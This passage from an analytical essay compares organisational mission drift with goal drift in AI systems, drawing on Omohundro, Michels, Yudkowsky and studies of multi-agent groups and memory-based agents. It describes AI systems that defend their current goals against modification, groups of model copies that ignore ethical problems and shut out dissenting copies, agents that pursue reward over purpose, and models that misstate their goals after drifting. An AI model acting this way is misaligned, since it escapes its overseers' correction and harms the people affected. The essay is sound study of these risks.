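| Upkeep replaces the cause | A cause that seems hopeless, and members who can leave | Unlikely: a model has no members | Unlikely, unless it values its survival for its own sake | Possible: copies that object may drop out |
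| A new mission succeeds the old one | A goal that can be completed, and resources with other uses | Likely: developers give a useful model new tasks | Unlikely: completing a goal is no reason to want a different one | Possible: the owners may assign new work |
| Newcomers bring other aims | Turnover, and recruits who differ from the founders | Possible: a new model may differ from the one it replaces | Possible: a redesigned successor may differ, though an exact copy won't | Unlikely: the newcomers are copies too |
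| Early features persist | A short period of openness, after which change is difficult | Possible: it depends on the training method | Likely: it would defend the goal it had when it gained control | Likely: every copy starts with the same weights |
| A lock protects the mission | Guardians who can enforce a fixed purpose | Possible: developers can test a model against written rules, but can also rewrite them | Possible: it can store its goal exactly, but still has to interpret it | Possible: copies can check one another, but may make the same mistakes |

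The comparison works best for a model that developers train, especially when the model is compared with a company's staff instead of its leaders. Other people decide what to reward, and the model may learn to pursue the reward instead of the purpose behind it, just as an employment adviser whose managers count interviews may aim for more interviews instead of helping people find work. A system that controls its own modification is more like a founder trying to lock in a company's mission. For such a system, the verdict is often "possible" because much depends on whether it notices a change in its goals and how much power other agents have over it.

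### Adding people is not adding intelligence

An organisation grows more capable mainly by adding people, which helps with some tasks much more than others. Arbital's page gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. The company could pick its best player, but the other employees wouldn't make that player much stronger. In a real chess match, Garry Kasparov beat "the World". Boeing, by contrast, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because many people can work on different parts at once.

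Adding people helps little when a task depends on the best individual. As a rough calculation, if ability at the task follows a bell curve, the best of 100,000 randomly chosen people will typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten million about 5.3. Making a company a hundred times larger would therefore raise the ability of its best member by less than one standard deviation.

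Arbital's page suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Predicting how a decision will affect the mission is probably like Go too, because somebody has to understand how the whole organisation works. Another 10,000 employees won't make the board much better at this, and will give it more to keep track of. An AI system that became more intelligent might get better at predicting the effects of its own decisions as it got better at everything else.

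Berlan found no sign that nonprofits changed their missions more as their revenue grew. But higher revenue doesn't make an organisation more intelligent, so his result doesn't test Bostrom's claim that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their reasons for protecting their goals.

### Staff who leave and copies that don't

Organisations also lose people who understand their missions and have to replace them with others who may not. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, argues that a company staffed by AI could avoid this problem by copying its best workers. He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. Since the copies would all want the same thing, he expects no conflict between the managers' interests and the company's. He also quotes the writer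 Gwern Branwen, who argues that successful companies don't clone themselves and take over the economy because they are made up of people, who are harder to copy than DNA. Patel was only 25 per cent sure that his picture of AI companies was roughly right.

Using exact copies of a model would solve the problem of newcomers with different aims, but a group of copies can still behave differently from one copy working alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single copies of Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, and to groups of copies with different jobs. Most of the tasks were requests for business advice. One was to increase a regional bank's profits. Countrywide Financial had once done this through discriminatory lending, which led to a $335 million settlement.

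The groups did better on the business goals but followed Anthropic's published principles for its models less closely. Single copies scored about 2.9 points higher than groups on a seven-point scale for following the principles. Part of this gap arose because single copies refused the task more often, but about 2.3 points remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from groups, also judged the groups' proposals less ethical.

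The transcripts suggest two main causes. When a manager divided up the work, copies with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethical problems not mentioned in their instructions. Copies that did raise concerns often got no reply, and the others then left those copies out of later emails. As in the Townsend clubs, the result depended on who stayed involved, although here all the members started with the same weights.

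Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, showed almost no gap in the consultancy tasks and in a task about treating hospital patients, but the gap was as large as before in a task about recommending news articles. OpenAI's models showed a gap in only some of the tasks. The problem therefore isn't inevitable, but training a model to behave well on its own doesn't reliably prevent it.

Copies can also diverge if each keeps its own memories. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models that could consult records of their past tasks. None of the models gave unsafe responses when tested without a memory, but they became less safe as they accumulated experience. Some also relied on shortcuts that had worked before, even when these no longer served the user. If a company copied its best AI manager 30,000 times, the copies might no longer agree after a year.

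A group may develop preferences that none of its members had at the start. Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired up language models and rewarded each pair for choosing the same word. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results would look the same if the models were drawing on what they learned in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the purpose was to study how groups of models behave in a standard experiment. It reports that groups favoured some words even when individual models had no initial preference, and that a small committed minority could overturn an established choice. But agreeing on a word is very different from adopting a goal. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, describes how shared norms and a hierarchy that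 nobody had assigned emerged among about 1,200 AI agents, though some declined to join in.

Even if the copies agreed perfectly, their owners might have trouble supervising them. Patel expects AI managers to know everything that happens in a company while its shareholders know almost nothing. Michels thought party leaders became hard to control partly because they knew things that ordinary members didn't. The gap in knowledge between AI managers and shareholders would be much larger.

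### The failures nobody sees

Historians and sociologists know little about many organisations that closed, so they may overestimate or underestimate how long missions last. The record of AI systems is incomplete for a different reason. A company can abandon its mission and survive as long as it has enough customers, but developers will probably retrain or withhold a model that visibly abandons the goal they intended. They may still release a model whose goals have changed in a way they haven't noticed.

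The companies we can study are mostly those whose changes didn't ruin them, while the AI systems in use are those whose changes, if any, got past the tests. So we can't estimate how often AI systems' goals change simply by reusing a statistical correction for failed companies missing from the record. AI developers can, however, keep old versions of a model and test them again years later, whereas nobody can restart a bankrupt company to see whether it would have kept its mission.

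### Training and the market

Defenders of the comparison can reply that an agent's makeup matters less than what shapes its behaviour. A market rewards a company for making money, and training rewards an AI system for getting high scores. Neither reward depends directly on the goal the founders or developers had in mind, so if the reward and the goal conflict, we should expect the agent's behaviour to move towards whatever earns the reward.

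Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gives a reason to doubt that markets shape companies very strongly. Incompetent companies go bankrupt, but for selection to have a large effect over time, new companies must resemble the successful ones that came before them. He explains this with Price's equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

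Suppose half of all companies put profit first, and each of these leads on average to 1.2 companies in the next generation, while each of the others leads to 0.8. The covariance between putting profit first and the number of successors is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. If new companies always have the same priority as their predecessors, the share that put profit first will rise from 50 to 60 per cent. If the resemblance is a quarter as strong, the share will rise to only 52.5 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks the resemblance between companies is weak because so much of a company's character depends on a few people.

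Readers of his essay objected that companies can copy successful ideas from one another, and that selection can have important effects without producing anything complicated. Both objections apply to missions, because dropping a mission is a simple change that other companies can copy. Market selection could therefore lead companies to drop their missions even if it couldn't gradually build a better kind of company.

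AI systems can pass on their characteristics much more accurately than companies can. *The Selfish Machine* discusses Hendrycks's argument that competitive AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differences in success and inheritance. A model's preferences can spread without developers copying its weights. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the output of larger ones and found that they picked up the larger models' political leanings, even when the training material contained no explicit questions about opinions. But Yudkowsky thinks that strong selection needs many generations and frequent replacement of a large part of the population, which a handful of AI developers may not provide.

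Besides selection among models, Kokotajlo's comparison covers how incentives change a company over the years and how training changes a single AI system. Training is the stronger influence, because managers have to guess which decisions caused a bad year, while a training algorithm can estimate how billions of weights affected a score and repeatedly adjust them all slightly.

The reply is therefore right about the direction of the change, but an AI system's goals may move further and faster than a company's. Liu and colleagues found that their models generally became more one-sided than the examples they learned from, at least on questions the training covered and when the models answered without reasoning first. Training can also be easier to reverse, because developers who notice an unwanted preference can choose new examples to counteract it, while a company usually can't change what the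 market rewards.

### What the comparison predicts

If organisations are a good guide to AI agents, the goals of AI systems will depend mainly on what others reward and who supplies their resources, and more capable systems won't necessarily keep their goals better. Suppose two systems have the same rewards and the same opportunity to choose their successors' training data, but one is much more intelligent. The history of organisations gives us little reason to expect the more intelligent one to reject more of the data that would change its goal. Omohundro's argument suggests that it will, provided it judges the data by its present goal and can predict what the data would do.

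If the comparison holds, AI systems will also keep professing their original goals after their behaviour has changed, as many organisations do. The investment experiment by Arike and colleagues is evidence against this, because GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal after it had drifted. But unlike many organisations, the agent had no donors or regulators to reassure. A better test would give some agents a reason to look faithful to their original goal and compare what they said with what they did.

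If Michels's theory applied to AI, large groups of copies should depart further from their rules than small ones. Shen and colleagues compared 90 arrangements of groups and found that size and structure made little difference to the gap between groups and single copies. But the groups had only 3 to 16 members. The German Social Democratic Party was thousands of times larger, and Michels thought its leaders gained power because the party had too many members to supervise them directly.

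The predictions differ most clearly for a goal that can be completed. When the polio foundation had a vaccine, its leaders looked for another cause that could use their chapters and volunteers. If an AI system protected its goal as Omohundro expected, and its only final goal was to rid the world of polio, it would have no reason to do the same. It would probably use its remaining resources to keep polio from coming back.
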